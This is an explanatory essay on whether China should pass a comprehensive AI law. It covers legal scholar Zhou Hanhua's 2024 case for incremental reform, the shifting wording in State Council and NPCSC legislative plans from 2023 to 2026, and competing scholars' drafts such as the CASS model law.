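# Zhou Hanhua on whether and when China should enact a comprehensive AI law

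## Zhou Hanhua and the AI law in China's legislative plans, 2023 to 2026

Zhou Hanhua (周汉华) is a legal scholar at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy in Beijing. He has taken a position on whether and when China should pass a comprehensive AI law, meaning one national statute covering artificial intelligence in general. Chinese lawyers and officials have considered this question for several years. China had no such law as of November 2026. It relies on general statutes, such as the Civil Code and the Cybersecurity Law, and on ministry rules for particular uses, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI. Zhi Zhenfeng, Zhou's colleague at the institute, described this arrangement in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, a July 2026 interview in the state legal newspaper Legal Daily.

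In his 2024 article *论我国人工智能立法的定位* (English title: "A Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Legislation in China"), Zhou argued for small, quick steps across many existing laws and warned against one-size-fits-all legislation. The government had a draft AI law on its official agenda that year. It removed the draft in 2025, and in 2026 it announced that it would speed up "comprehensive legislation".

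Zhou's field is administrative law, the law of how government bodies act, according to an old staff profile, 公法评论's *中国社会科学院法学研究所宪法行政法室及学者简介*. By June 2021 he was vice president of the institute, according to *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021), an interview published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Lawmakers have some reason to listen to him, because he has spent years developing proposals for legislation on open government information and personal data. In 2003 an office of China's cabinet commissioned his CASS team to study personal information protection, which led to a scholars' draft law two years later. In the interview he expected more detailed AI rules, but found it hard to say whether China should start with practical exploration or go straight to an AI "law", as the European Union was trying to do. He said that "all options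 should be explored."

Two other people named Zhou are involved in the same debate. Zhou Hui (周辉) led work on the CASS model law, a scholars' draft of a single AI statute, and Zhou Guangquan (周光权) is a senior legislator.

### How a bill gets from a plan to a vote

Two bodies publish legislative plans each year. The State Council, China's cabinet, lists the laws and regulations it intends to draft, revise or send to the legislature. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC), the permanent body that reviews and passes most Chinese laws, publishes its own list. NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the legislature, explains that the NPCSC's five-year plan ranks above both annual plans and needs the approval of the Communist Party's central leadership.

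Work on a government bill starts in a ministry. The State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), the notice that carried the 2025 legislative plan, sets out the drafters' duties. The drafting ministry must consult widely and negotiate with every other department whose responsibilities the bill touches. If the bill creates licences or tax breaks, or moves powers between departments, the offices in charge of those matters have to agree. The Ministry of Justice then reviews the text and may send it back. If ministries are deadlocked, the Ministry of Justice is supposed to take the dispute to a higher level so that it does not drag on.

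A bill that passes this stage goes to a State Council executive meeting for approval and then to the NPCSC. The NPCSC ordinarily reads a bill three times, at separate sessions, before voting, but it can hold fewer readings when there is broad agreement. A few especially important bills go to the full National People's Congress at its annual session in March. The environmental code did so in 2026, according to the NPCSC's plan for the year, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026). The plan also requires legislators to refer major questions that arise in lawmaking to the Party centre for instructions.

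A bill's rank within a plan matters. The annex to the State Council's 2023 plan, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, lists 17 bills under the heading 拟提请 ("to be submitted") and names the ministry responsible for each. Below them it lists 34 bills that the State Council was only "preparing to submit" (预备提请), with no ministry named. The NPCSC likewise separates the bills it means to review from a lower class of preparatory projects. NPC Observer (2024) judges that the preparatory projects will most likely pass eventually but are unlikely to come up within the year.

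Even listing a bill in the top rank doesn't commit anyone to a date. The State Council put 16 bills there in 2025. By the time the NPCSC finalised its own plan in April 2026, three had become law (on development planning, foreign trade and food safety), six were partway through review, and seven were still listed for a first reading. *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (ADVANT Nctm, 2026) reports only four of the 16 as outstanding, apparently counting the bills that the State Council carried over into its next plan. A bill can leave the State Council's list well before the legislature passes it. The social assistance bill has been slower than any of these. It was in the State Council's top rank in 2023 and again in 2025, and was still under review in 2026.

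The government can also adopt a measure that is not in a plan. ADVANT Nctm give the example of the K visa for young foreign scientists and engineers, which the government created in 2025 although that year's plan did not include the rule change. An entry in a plan is decent evidence of what officials intend and how they rank it, but a poor forecast of when a law will pass.

### The wording from 2023 to 2026

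| Source of the wording | Chinese phrase | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2023 | 预备提请全国人大常委会审议……人工智能法草案 | Preparing to submit to the NPCSC for review … a draft AI law |
| State Council plan, 2024 | 人工智能法草案 | A draft AI law, again on the list for submission |
| State Council plan, 2025 | 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作 | Advance legislative work for the healthy development of AI |
| State Council plan, 2026 | 加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法 | Speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI |
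| NPCSC plan, 2026 | 人工智能健康发展等方面的立法项目……视情安排审议 | Legislative projects on matters such as the healthy development of AI … review as circumstances allow |
| Planning agency, 3 November 2026 | 加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法 | Speed up foundational, comprehensive AI legislation |

The State Council released its 2023 legislative plan on 6 June 2023 (Digital Policy Alert, *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023*, 2023). The draft AI law was twenty-fifth of the 34 bills in the lower rank, between a broadcasting bill and a bill on pharmacists. ChatGPT was a few months old, and the press gave the entry rather more importance than its position warranted. Feng's *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* (2023) presented it as part of a race with Europe and the United States. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) was more careful and described the timeline as unclear.

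A law with the lower rank may pass within a few years or remain in preparation. The national development planning law was on the same list as the AI law in 2023, rose to the top rank in 2025 and passed in 2026. The telecommunications law was also on that list, but was still a preparatory project in 2026.

The State Council issued its 2024 legislative plan on 9 May, with 21 bills for submission to the legislature, according to China IP Law Update's *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* (2024). The draft AI law was on the list again, and the law firm Akin told its clients in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) that the government would submit it within the year, but no submission followed. The NPCSC's own plan, published on 8 May, contained no AI bill. After listing 23 preparatory projects by title, it called for research on several broader subjects, including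 "the healthy development of artificial intelligence", in NPC Observer's translation.

A year later, the State Council adopted the legislature's phrase in its 2025 plan. The AI entry, one short sentence at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, calls for advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI. The annex lists 16 bills in the top rank and 25 in the lower one, but the AI law is not among them.

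### Dropped, delayed or recast

The change in 2025 admits of three readings, and the plan itself contains no explanation that would settle the matter.

The idea that the government had dropped the law is the weakest of them. Chinese ministries study many projects that never get into a plan, and a separate line in the 2025 plan directs them to continue that work. AI still had its own sentence, so it ranked above those projects. The State Council used nearly the same wording that year for outbound investment ("推进对外投资立法"), another field where it wanted rules but didn't list a bill.

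Most observers at the time saw a delay. The day after the plan came out, the consultancy Trivium China wrote in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". If anything, this understates the change, since the plan no longer listed a draft that had been there for two years. Six weeks earlier, Zhou Guangquan, vice chair of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, had told a forum in Beijing that lawmakers saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law. He was also reluctant to borrow the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). His remarks are the closest thing to an official reason, though he spoke from the legislature's side and it was the cabinet that rewrote the entry. The silence lasted into the next year. The legislature's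 committees offered no meaningful update on the AI law when they reported on the bills that delegates had proposed in 2025, according to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*.

The plans had changed in scope as well as timing. A "draft AI law" (人工智能法草案) is a single titled statute, while "legislative work" (立法工作) can mean a statute, a cabinet regulation, or new clauses in existing laws. Lawmakers did the last of these when they added AI provisions to the revised Cybersecurity Law, which Legal Daily's interviewee Zhi counts as part of the legal basis for governing AI. The government had probably made the project open-ended and dropped the timetable. Outsiders could not tell from the text whether it had decided against a single statute or had only stopped promising one.

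### Comprehensive legislation returns

The first signals of 2026 were cautious. In March the NPCSC said in its annual work report that it would strengthen *research* on legislation for AI and similar fields. Xu Anbiao, an NPCSC member, told Global Times (2026) that legislating for AI was a hard problem worldwide, including in China.

Both plans then appeared on 11 May, as Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported. The State Council now undertook to speed up "comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) for the healthy development of AI. Legal Daily quoted a second undertaking, to work faster on legislation for the things all AI systems depend on, such as data, computing power and algorithms, and for the most important settings in which people use them. The government had therefore committed itself to a general measure and a set of specific ones, without ranking the two.

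The NPCSC was more cautious. Its paragraph on preparatory projects names 22 laws that it may make or revise. AI comes after these, as one of four subject areas listed without a title, along with the tax system, support for agriculture and online abuse. For every item in the paragraph, the bodies concerned should press on with research and drafting, and the NPCSC will arrange review as circumstances allow (视情安排审议). This wording lets the NPCSC take up an AI bill during the year if one is submitted, but does not oblige anyone to produce one.

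Officials from different agencies then described the project differently. On 27 May Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, spoke of speeding up the *study* and advancement of comprehensive AI legislation, in a broadcast report by Ji (2026), *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. On 31 July the spokesman of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, went further and used the old title, promising to speed up the legislative process for the "AI Law" (人工智能法), according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. The difference in tone may only reflect the agencies' roles, since the Justice Ministry has to review the bill and settle disputes over it, while the planning agency handles industrial policy. Still, the July remark is the best evidence that at least some of the people working on the project take "comprehensive legislation" to mean a single statute.

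Zhi did not take the May plans to mean that a law was coming soon. In his Legal Daily interview, he said China's path was to legislate field by field first and pass a unified AI law once conditions are ripe. His priorities for the next three to five years included rules on training data, clearer liability, and moving existing requirements such as algorithm filing from ministry rules to a higher level of law.

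On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the planning agency's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would review its experience of governing AI and speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. Wang called this the "four beams and eight pillars" (四梁八柱) of a system of AI laws and regulations, a stock phrase for a building's load-bearing parts. The May plan had not used the word "foundational" (基础性). Together with the building image, it suggests a framework law, which sets principles and institutions and leaves the detail to later rules. The second undertaking remained, and now included safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system. Wang gave no date, and no official draft bill had appeared by then.

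Zhou Hanhua appears not to have commented publicly on any of these wording changes, so his view of them can only be inferred from what he wrote in 2024, when the plan still included a draft law. The next official indication of the law's status will be the NPCSC's plan for 2027. If the committee keeps to its usual calendar, its chairpersons will approve that plan in principle in December 2026 and publish a revised version the following spring.

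## Zhou Hanhua's case for small steps across many laws

Zhou published his article in the fifth issue of 2024 of *Modern Law Science* (现代法学), the journal of Southwest University of Political Science and Law. Most of his colleagues wanted an AI law soon, and academics had recently released two drafts of one. In their introduction to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a collection of short papers by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, the editors described speeding up AI legislation as the mainstream academic view. They said scholars still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and detailed rules.

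Zhou started with a more basic question, which was what kind of thing Chinese law takes AI to be. The key word in his title is 定位, "positioning", meaning the place lawmakers assign to AI within the legal system. The English title uses "A Roadmap" instead, which suggests a timetable, but Zhou's abstract doesn't contain one. The abstract sets out his argument in five dense sentences without examples, and several of its terms need explaining.

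### Two classifications

Zhou writes that Chinese law has already formed two positions on AI. One places it under information content management, the regulation of what people and companies publish and spread online. The other treats it as a matter of scientific, technological and industrial development.

The content classification appears in China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, and its rules on deep synthesis (software that generates or alters text, voices, faces and video), which took effect in January 2023. Both have "internet information services" in their titles. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang (2026), a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, writes that the algorithm rules responded to worries about information bubbles and the manipulation of public opinion, as well as unfair competition. The deep synthesis rules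 responded to worries about misinformation and stolen identities. The technology classification appears in the Science and Technology Progress Law, a statute for encouraging research, and in the legislative plans, which refer to AI's "healthy development".

Zhou then argues that filing AI under content management is a category mistake, because it puts a new quality productive force under the management of the superstructure. In Marxist terms, productive forces are the tools, skills and technology with which a society produces things, and the superstructure is the law, politics, ideology and culture that rest on the economy. "New quality productive forces" (新质生产力) is the current official term for growth driven by advanced technology. In the orthodox account, the superstructure has to adapt as the productive forces develop, and institutions that fail to adapt hold production back. To an official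 reader this is a fairly sharp criticism, because it implies that China regulates a means of production as if it were a form of media.

Zhou objects to governing AI with rules that officials designed for ideology and culture. Doing so, he writes, inevitably produces various mismatches (错配). He can't mean that the law should leave AI alone, because law is itself part of the superstructure in this scheme.

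The abstract doesn't list the mismatches, but some are easy to identify. Content rules are written for publishers and platforms that can choose what to release, and their standard is the material's effect on the public. A language model writes a new answer for each user, so its developer can make bad answers less likely but can't read each one first. Much of the model's output, such as a spreadsheet formula or the summary of a lease, also has no bearing on public opinion.

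Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, sees the same inheritance as an advantage. In Legal Daily's July 2026 interview with him and Zhi Zhenfeng, Dai said that regulators had developed reusable tools from their experience with social media, online games and e-commerce, and that these tools let them keep up with new AI products. Both men may be right, since regulators can reuse a tool quickly even if it fits AI badly. How much the bad fit matters depends on how much of AI's harm comes from what it publishes, which is nearly all of it for fabricated news and almost none for a biased loan decision or a faulty factory robot.

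Some harms don't fit well into either of Zhou's categories. In 2026 China adopted rules for AI systems that imitate human companions, and Zhang presents them as a response to emotional dependence and social isolation, which go beyond information and content. These harms are hardly matters of industrial development either, and would fit better under consumer protection or public health.

### One service under both classifications

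China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI show why the choice matters. Zhou doesn't mention them in his abstract, so the comparison that follows illustrates his categories with an example that isn't his.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft of the measures on 11 April 2023. It issued the final version on 13 July together with six other bodies: the planning agency, the ministries responsible for education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The measures took effect on 15 August.

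The measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), apply to services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold core socialist values. It bans content that incites subversion, damages the country's image or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, along with obscene material and false and harmful information. The article also imposes duties that have little to do with content management. Providers must take effective steps against discrimination when they design algorithms and choose training data. They must respect intellectual property, and they may not use an advantage in algorithms, data or platforms to monopolise a market.

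The law firm Han Kun summarises the procedural requirements in a client note, 汉坤 (2026). If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and complete a filing or registration. Providers should keep a ledger of where their training data came from, and establish whether they obtained it lawfully and who owns the rights. When they find illegal content, they have to deal with it promptly and train the model further so that it stops producing such material.

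Suppose a company offers the public a chatbot that drafts contracts and answers questions about tax. An official who classifies it as information content will first ask whether it can influence public opinion. A chatbot that answers anyone in free text probably can, so the company has to go through the assessment and the filing. It also has to stop the model from producing political material that few customers would ask for. The harm that a wrong answer about tax could cause does not trigger the assessment.

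An official who classifies the same chatbot as technology will ask what the company needs and what harm its product could do. The company needs court judgments, tax rulings and other text to train the chatbot, and the law could help by settling when developers may use them. The chatbot could introduce errors into a customer's contract or tax return. Contract law, tort law and consumer protection law already deal with bad advice, and lawmakers could adapt them where AI creates gaps. The bans on illegal content would presumably still apply, because Article 4 refers to content that laws and administrative regulations already prohibit. But they would no longer determine how the state treats the product as a whole.

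If a law firm runs the same model for its own staff, the measures do not apply, because Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. One would expect this of a content rule, since nobody has published anything. The exemption also partly weakens Zhou's complaint, because it confines the mismatch to products for the public. Laboratories and factories, where AI looks most like a productive force, are outside these rules.

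Zhou's objection applies more strongly to the April draft, which covered the development of models as well as the services built on them. Kawashima Fujio, a legal scholar at Kobe University, calls the draft extremely control-minded and describes the July text as an abrupt turn towards innovation (川島 2025, *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*). Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin, lawyers at Han Kun, trace the exemption for research and internal use to public comments on the draft, and say it greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing their models (2023, *平衡与发展*).

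The officials also changed the measures' legal basis. A comparison of the two texts by Cai Peng (2023) of the law firm Zhong Lun shows that Article 1 of the draft cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and that the final version added the Science and Technology Progress Law. One regulation therefore contained both of Zhou's classifications a year before he wrote about them, although the content duties remained central. Zhang similarly reads the measures as concentrating on services, particularly content security, and leaving developers room at the model level.

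The episode is better evidence for asking companies what they think than for preferring small rules to large ones. Zhou could take some encouragement from its speed, since officials turned a severe draft into a milder rule in three months, and it is hard to imagine them revising a statute that quickly. But they made the correction during consultation, before the rule bound anyone, and the drafters of a national law have to consult too.

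In *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径*, Qin Ruibiao (2024) makes a different criticism of the measures from Zhou's. Qin argues that their main tools (grading risks, holding platforms responsible, making algorithms transparent) come from an earlier era of AI and do not yet fit an industry in which one firm supplies a large model and others build applications on it. Reclassifying AI from content to technology wouldn't solve this problem, since a technology law could just as easily place its duties on the wrong firm.

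### What "asymmetric" might mean

Zhou then argues that AI law has an "asymmetric" character (非对称性), and that to reflect this the law must classify AI as frontier technology and a new quality productive force. He lists asymmetry as a keyword but does not define it in the abstract.

In telecoms, "asymmetric regulation" usually means regulating the dominant operator more strictly than its new competitors. That meaning fits poorly here because it concerns the size of companies, while Zhou's sentence is about how to classify a technology.

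Zhou's closing warning that a one-size-fits-all law could do damage that is hard to undo may explain the asymmetry better. When a law is too loose on some point, people suffer a visible harm and officials add a rule. An overly strict law is harder to correct because nobody can point to the products that companies never built, and the agencies that administer it acquire an interest in keeping it. A legislator who can't tell which mistake is more likely should prefer the one that is easier to repair. On this reading, the classification matters because content management starts from control and grants exceptions, while technology policy starts from permission and adds prohibitions. This is an inference from how Zhou's sentences fit together, and he may mean something else.

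If he does mean this, the argument has a weakness, because some safety failures are also hard to undo. A developer who has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies, and a person whose facial data leaks can't change their face. In such cases the asymmetry favours rules made in advance. Zhou keeps safety as a basic principle, but he offers no test in the abstract for deciding which harms can wait for a later rule.

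Zhou's principles, safety and development, do little to distinguish him from anyone else. Article 3 of the 2023 measures already commits the state to giving the two equal weight, and the papers by Yang and colleagues open with a section that makes the same pairing the core aim of an AI law. Scholars who agree on the principles can still disagree about whether to write a statute, and Zhou bases his answer more on the classification than on the principles.

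### Many branches of law, and repeal

Zhou would carry out the change by enacting, amending, repealing and interpreting laws (立改废释) across different branches of law (部门法), such as civil, criminal and administrative law. The English abstract mistranslates 部门法 as "laws by different departments", which reads as though each ministry should write its own. The error matters because China already has many ministry rules on AI, and Zhou is asking for something broader.

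The four methods can all serve the same goal. To make training data easier to obtain, for example, legislators could enact a new law on access to public records, amend the copyright statute to permit training, repeal an approval requirement that slows data sharing, or issue an interpretation that the copyright statute already permits training. None of these steps requires a general definition of AI, which is one of the harder parts of a comprehensive law to write.

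Zhou puts unusual emphasis on repeal. He wants lawmakers to review and abolish rules and practices (做法) that hinder AI, and to establish ideas, norms and institutions that promote both its safety and its development. Including practices is shrewd, because an official who habitually asks for one more document can delay a product even when no regulation requires it. Zhou calls the combined result a paradigm change in the rule of law, though he wants to reach it in small steps.

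Zhou's emphasis on repeal separates him from others who use similar language. Zhang praises China's "small, fast and targeted approach" to AI, and Zhi used an equivalent Chinese phrase, 小快灵, in the Legal Daily interview. Yao Xu recommended "moving fast in small steps", almost exactly Zhou's wording, in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). But every step in Zhang's history added rules. Regulators issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI, labels for synthetic content and AI companions, each in response to a new concern and several directly about content. China could continue like this for another decade without repealing anything, which would follow only half of Zhou's method and achieve little of his aim.

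Zhou is less specific about who should bear which duties once the law has reclassified AI. Ding Xiaodong of Renmin University proposes a similar but more detailed scheme in *人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024). He would regulate risk by industry, by sector and by existing legal relationship, concentrating on those who use AI and on the products that contain it. Providers of AI systems would largely regulate themselves, except on limited matters such as national security and major threats to public safety. The law would also treat companies differently from public authorities, and rely on tort suits after the event to discipline the companies. Under such a scheme, the firm that sells the tax chatbot would answer for bad advice, and the developer of the underlying model usually would not. Zhou may or may not agree with that allocation, but Ding shows that a definite programme can work through existing law.

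Small steps are quick with only some of these tools. A ministry can rewrite its own rule in months, but a change to the copyright statute has to go through the legislature, where even top-priority bills in the legislative plan can wait for years. Repeal is harder still, because the agency that runs an approval has to give it up or be overruled from above, and a ministry can't use its own rule to override a statute. A single national law could repeal many lower-level rules at once, so someone who shared Zhou's dislike of obstructive regulation might well prefer a comprehensive law.

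### Whether Zhou rejects a single law

Zhou describes the right pace as 小步快跑, "small steps, running fast". He wants lawmakers to act often rather than wait, and to keep each step small enough to correct.

The case for small steps over one large statute depends on how hard a statute is to change. A national AI law would need definitions, and these could become outdated as the technology changed. Companies would organize their compliance departments around those definitions, and agencies would base their powers on them. Yao adds that the broader implications of a new thing often become visible only after about ten years. If so, a legislature that writes detailed duties in the second year is mostly guessing.

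A single AI law need not impose the same rules on every use, however. Lin Huanmin (2024), in *论人工智能立法的基本路径*, proposes a law that states rights and duties, some of them new, in abstract terms, so that their weight can vary from one use to another. Regulators would adjust the details through sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) and legislation that delegates power to them.

Zhou warns against legislation that is 一刀切, which literally means to cut everything with one stroke of the knife. Chinese writers commonly use the phrase to criticize officials who apply the same measure to unlike cases. A statute that required the same approval for a toy chatbot and a surgical robot would fit that description, but a short law that set out principles and named the responsible agencies might not.

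Zhou does not say in the abstract whether he would accept that shorter law. His reliance on existing branches of law suggests that he sees no need for a separate statute. But he also wants the basic principles made clear as the foundation for everything else, and these could be written into a thin framework law, a policy document or the opening articles of existing statutes. He also does not say whether small steps should eventually lead to a unified law. Zhi explicitly says they should, but sharing an employer with Zhi does not mean that Zhou agrees.

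Zhou seems not to have clarified the point since. No known interview or talk from 2025 or 2026 includes his position on a single AI statute. Judging by the 2024 text, he opposes a law that would impose uniform requirements on all AI and wants most of the change to come through existing laws. He has not publicly ruled out a thin general statute, now or later.

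## The case for a single framework law

Many supporters of an AI law want something close to the thin general statute that Zhou Hanhua did not rule out. Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, argued for a law in the style of "general provisions" (总则式) in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?", 2024). The law would aim to promote development, and lawmakers would complete it over time.

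In a Chinese code, the general provisions come first and set out the purposes, principles and common rules that the later parts depend on. The legislature passed the general provisions of the Civil Code in 2017, three years before the rest. An AI law that followed this pattern would start with aims, rights and institutions, and add the detailed regimes as the technology settled. Zhang also treats the law as part of China's competition and cooperation with other countries over rules. A single statute is easier to present to a foreign government than a few dozen amended clauses.

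### How a general law could stay flexible

In the May 2024 Beihang University symposium collected by Yang and colleagues, Zhang addressed the objection that a single law would be rigid. The statute would require a regulator to grade AI systems and revise the grades as technology and uses change. Zhang argued that this would prevent unreasonable one-size-fits-all (一刀切) regulation. Zhou Hanhua used the same phrase in his own warning a few months later.

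Only developers and providers of "critical AI" would have the heavy duties of assessing and disclosing risks and preparing for emergencies. Everyone else would have lighter obligations. Zhang defined critical AI as AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a major effect on a person's life, liberty or dignity, and foundation models (large models on which others build applications) above a certain level of capability.

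Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law suggested in the same symposium that the law should state what is settled and leave the rest blank. Even the Civil Code, which covers a far more mature field, leaves many gaps. For example, he would leave out property rights in data because lawyers don't yet agree on them. Clauses reading "except where the law provides otherwise" would let a later statute on, say, self-driving cars replace the general rule. Cheng Ying, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, described the drafting principle as "better coarse than fine" (宜粗不宜细).

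This flexibility answers much of the objection to uniform rules, but a coarse statute leaves the important decisions to the regulator, who can tighten a grade as quickly as relax it. The flexibility also does not extend to the definition of AI or the choice of regulator, which the statute would fix.

The scholars' draft from Zhang's own group, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), is also long, with more than ninety articles. According to Zheng, it singles out nine kinds of AI for special treatment, including AI in courts, news, medicine and social credit.

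### Gaps, overlaps and weak rules

Wang Yi, who works at the same CASS institute as Zhou Hanhua, gives the fullest recent argument against scattered rules in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026). Wang argues that these rules leave some activities unregulated and regulate others twice. Legislators who write rules field by field can respond quickly to a new technology, but they define the same terms differently and repeat or contradict one another. A single law would give companies one set of duties and officials one standard to enforce, leaving less room for selective enforcement.

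Wang would organise the law around trust. People can accept a system they don't understand if they expect it to treat them fairly and know they can challenge its decisions and get compensation for harm. The statute should therefore set minimum requirements for data security, explanation and the tracing of responsibility, and ban discrimination and the abuse of data. Beyond these rules, developers would be free to do as they liked. Wang expects such abstract rules to need few revisions as the technology changes.

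Wang gives little evidence of the gaps and overlaps, but the Beihang symposium provided an example of each. Cheng reported that companies had trouble distinguishing the government's assessment of large models from its ethics review of science and technology, and that the two partly overlapped. Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law pointed out that the rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI cover only services, because the internet regulator's powers are limited. Self-driving cars and surgical robots are products, so these rules don't cover them, though vehicle and medical-device regulators partly fill the gap. Han and Zhou Hanhua describe much the same defect, which Zhou attributes to the classification of AI as content and Han to the remit of the agency that wrote the rules.

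General-purpose models are a harder case for Zhou. Cheng cited a British government white paper for the point that these models are too wide-ranging to fit within any existing regulator's remit. The branches of law Zhou wants to use can allocate liability after a model causes harm, but none of them obviously puts an official in charge of the model beforehand.

Zhou Hui, who led work on the CASS model law, argued in the symposium that the existing rules rank too low in the legal system, which limits their scope and the regulatory tools they can provide. For instance, a Chinese ministry can't create a licence in its own rules and can impose only modest fines. This is a good reason to legislate by statute, but it doesn't require a single statute, since Zhou Hanhua's method includes amending existing ones.

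Zhou Hui gave another reason in a December 2024 lecture at Nanchang University, *人工智能立法：全球治理与中国方案*. He said that ethics review was too abstract and proceeded case by case, that leading companies had too little practical guidance, and that the experts were not representative or neutral enough. He concluded that China should move towards governing AI by rules.

A statute could also restrain officials. In *人工智能立法* (2024), Xu Wei and Zhang Limei of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications list unclear aims and regulators among the faults of the current system. They want the law to draw an explicit safety line, partly to stop "pan-securitisation" (泛安全化), or treating everything as a security matter. This argument should carry weight with anyone who shares Zhou Hanhua's dislike of obstructive practices, because officials can stretch an unwritten limit more easily than a written one.

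Support for legislation continued after the State Council dropped the draft AI law from its 2025 plan. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reports that Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser and vice president of Zhang's university, called in Legal Daily that December for progress on legislation to promote AI's healthy development. His wording was much the same as the plan's and doesn't specify a single statute. In an article posted the same month, Zhou Hui called a sound legal framework a "safety valve" for AI, according to China Services Info's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*.

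The academic support is narrower than it appears from the number of names. Six of the eight contributors to the Beihang symposium had helped to write the scholars' draft, and Zhou Hui had led the rival draft. The editors' choice of contributors is therefore poor evidence for their claim that most Chinese academics wanted faster legislation, though the claim may be true.

### The CASS model law

Zhou Hui's team released version 1.0 of the model law in August 2023. He was then deputy director of the CASS research office for cyber and information law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a forum of short commentaries.

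There is no evidence that Zhou Hanhua took part in the drafting. The forum credits the draft to Zhou Hui's team and mentions Zhou Hanhua only for his earlier work on privacy law. By version 2.0, which the drafters presented on 16 April 2024, the team included experts from 20 academies and universities and one company, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

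Under the first version, which DigiChina translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a new National AI Office would draw up a "negative list" of AI products and services that need a permit. When compiling the list, the office would weigh AI's importance to the economy and the damage that could follow if someone attacked, altered or misused a system.

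A company would need the permit before developing a listed product. The applicant would have to be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and would need qualified safety staff, an ethics review system and emergency plans. After a preliminary check of the papers, the office would have 45 days to decide and could extend this by ten days. If an upgrade changed the product's risks, the company would have to apply again. Working without a permit could cost it up to 4% of the previous year's revenue.

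Providers of anything not on the list would file basic information and a safety self-assessment within ten working days of launch. The tax chatbot discussed earlier would probably fall into this group, so its maker could release it first and file afterwards. That looks lighter than the present system, under which such a service has to pass a security assessment. But the model law also requires developers to carry out the safety evaluations mandated by other national rules. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer writing in the DigiChina forum, warned that filings and assessments under the new law could overlap with existing ones. If a comprehensive law leaves the old rules in force, it may add to the duplication that its supporters want to remove.

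Other contributors to the forum doubted the two central mechanisms. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the analyst Mingli Shi observed that the effect of the negative list would depend on its contents, for which the draft gave no clear criteria. A long or vague list could hold the technology back.

Shi was also sceptical about the new office, which was meant to end what Chinese officials call "nine dragons governing the waters" (九龙治水), where several agencies claim authority over the same thing. Lawmakers had tried something similar for privacy when they made the internet regulator the coordinator of personal data protection, but the market regulator, the industry ministry and the police all kept their roles. Shi concluded that an AI office would need real powers of its own and that other agencies would have to lose some of theirs. Such transfers need other offices'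 consent at the drafting stage, so the change that would do most to end the overlap is also likely to be among the hardest to pass.

### What version 2.0 changed

The second version kept the permits and the single regulator, and relaxed much of the rest. In version 1.0, every provider outside the negative list had to file. Version 2.0 required this only of providers with more than a certain number of users, as Zhou Hui explained in the Beihang symposium. Companies that only did research and development would not have to file either. The user threshold was new, while the split between permits and filing, which Akin highlighted to its clients, was already in version 1.0.

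Version 2.0 also did more for open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. Qiheng Chen had complained in the DigiChina forum that the first version had no special provision for open-source models, whose developers may lack the money for ongoing compliance. Under certain conditions, the new text would reduce or waive liability for people who offer AI free and open source.

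The first version contained only a promise to explore suitable intellectual property rules for training data. The second proposed statutory licences and fair use, and lighter personal-data duties for developers of foundation models. It also added "AI special zones", whose cities would have more freedom to set their own rules, and tax credits for spending on safety.

Zhou Hui defended the negative list as an alternative to sorting all AI by risk, arguing that unclear risk categories would disrupt companies' plans and raise their costs. But the regulator would still have to judge risk to write the list, and companies would gain certainty only if the list were short and seldom changed.

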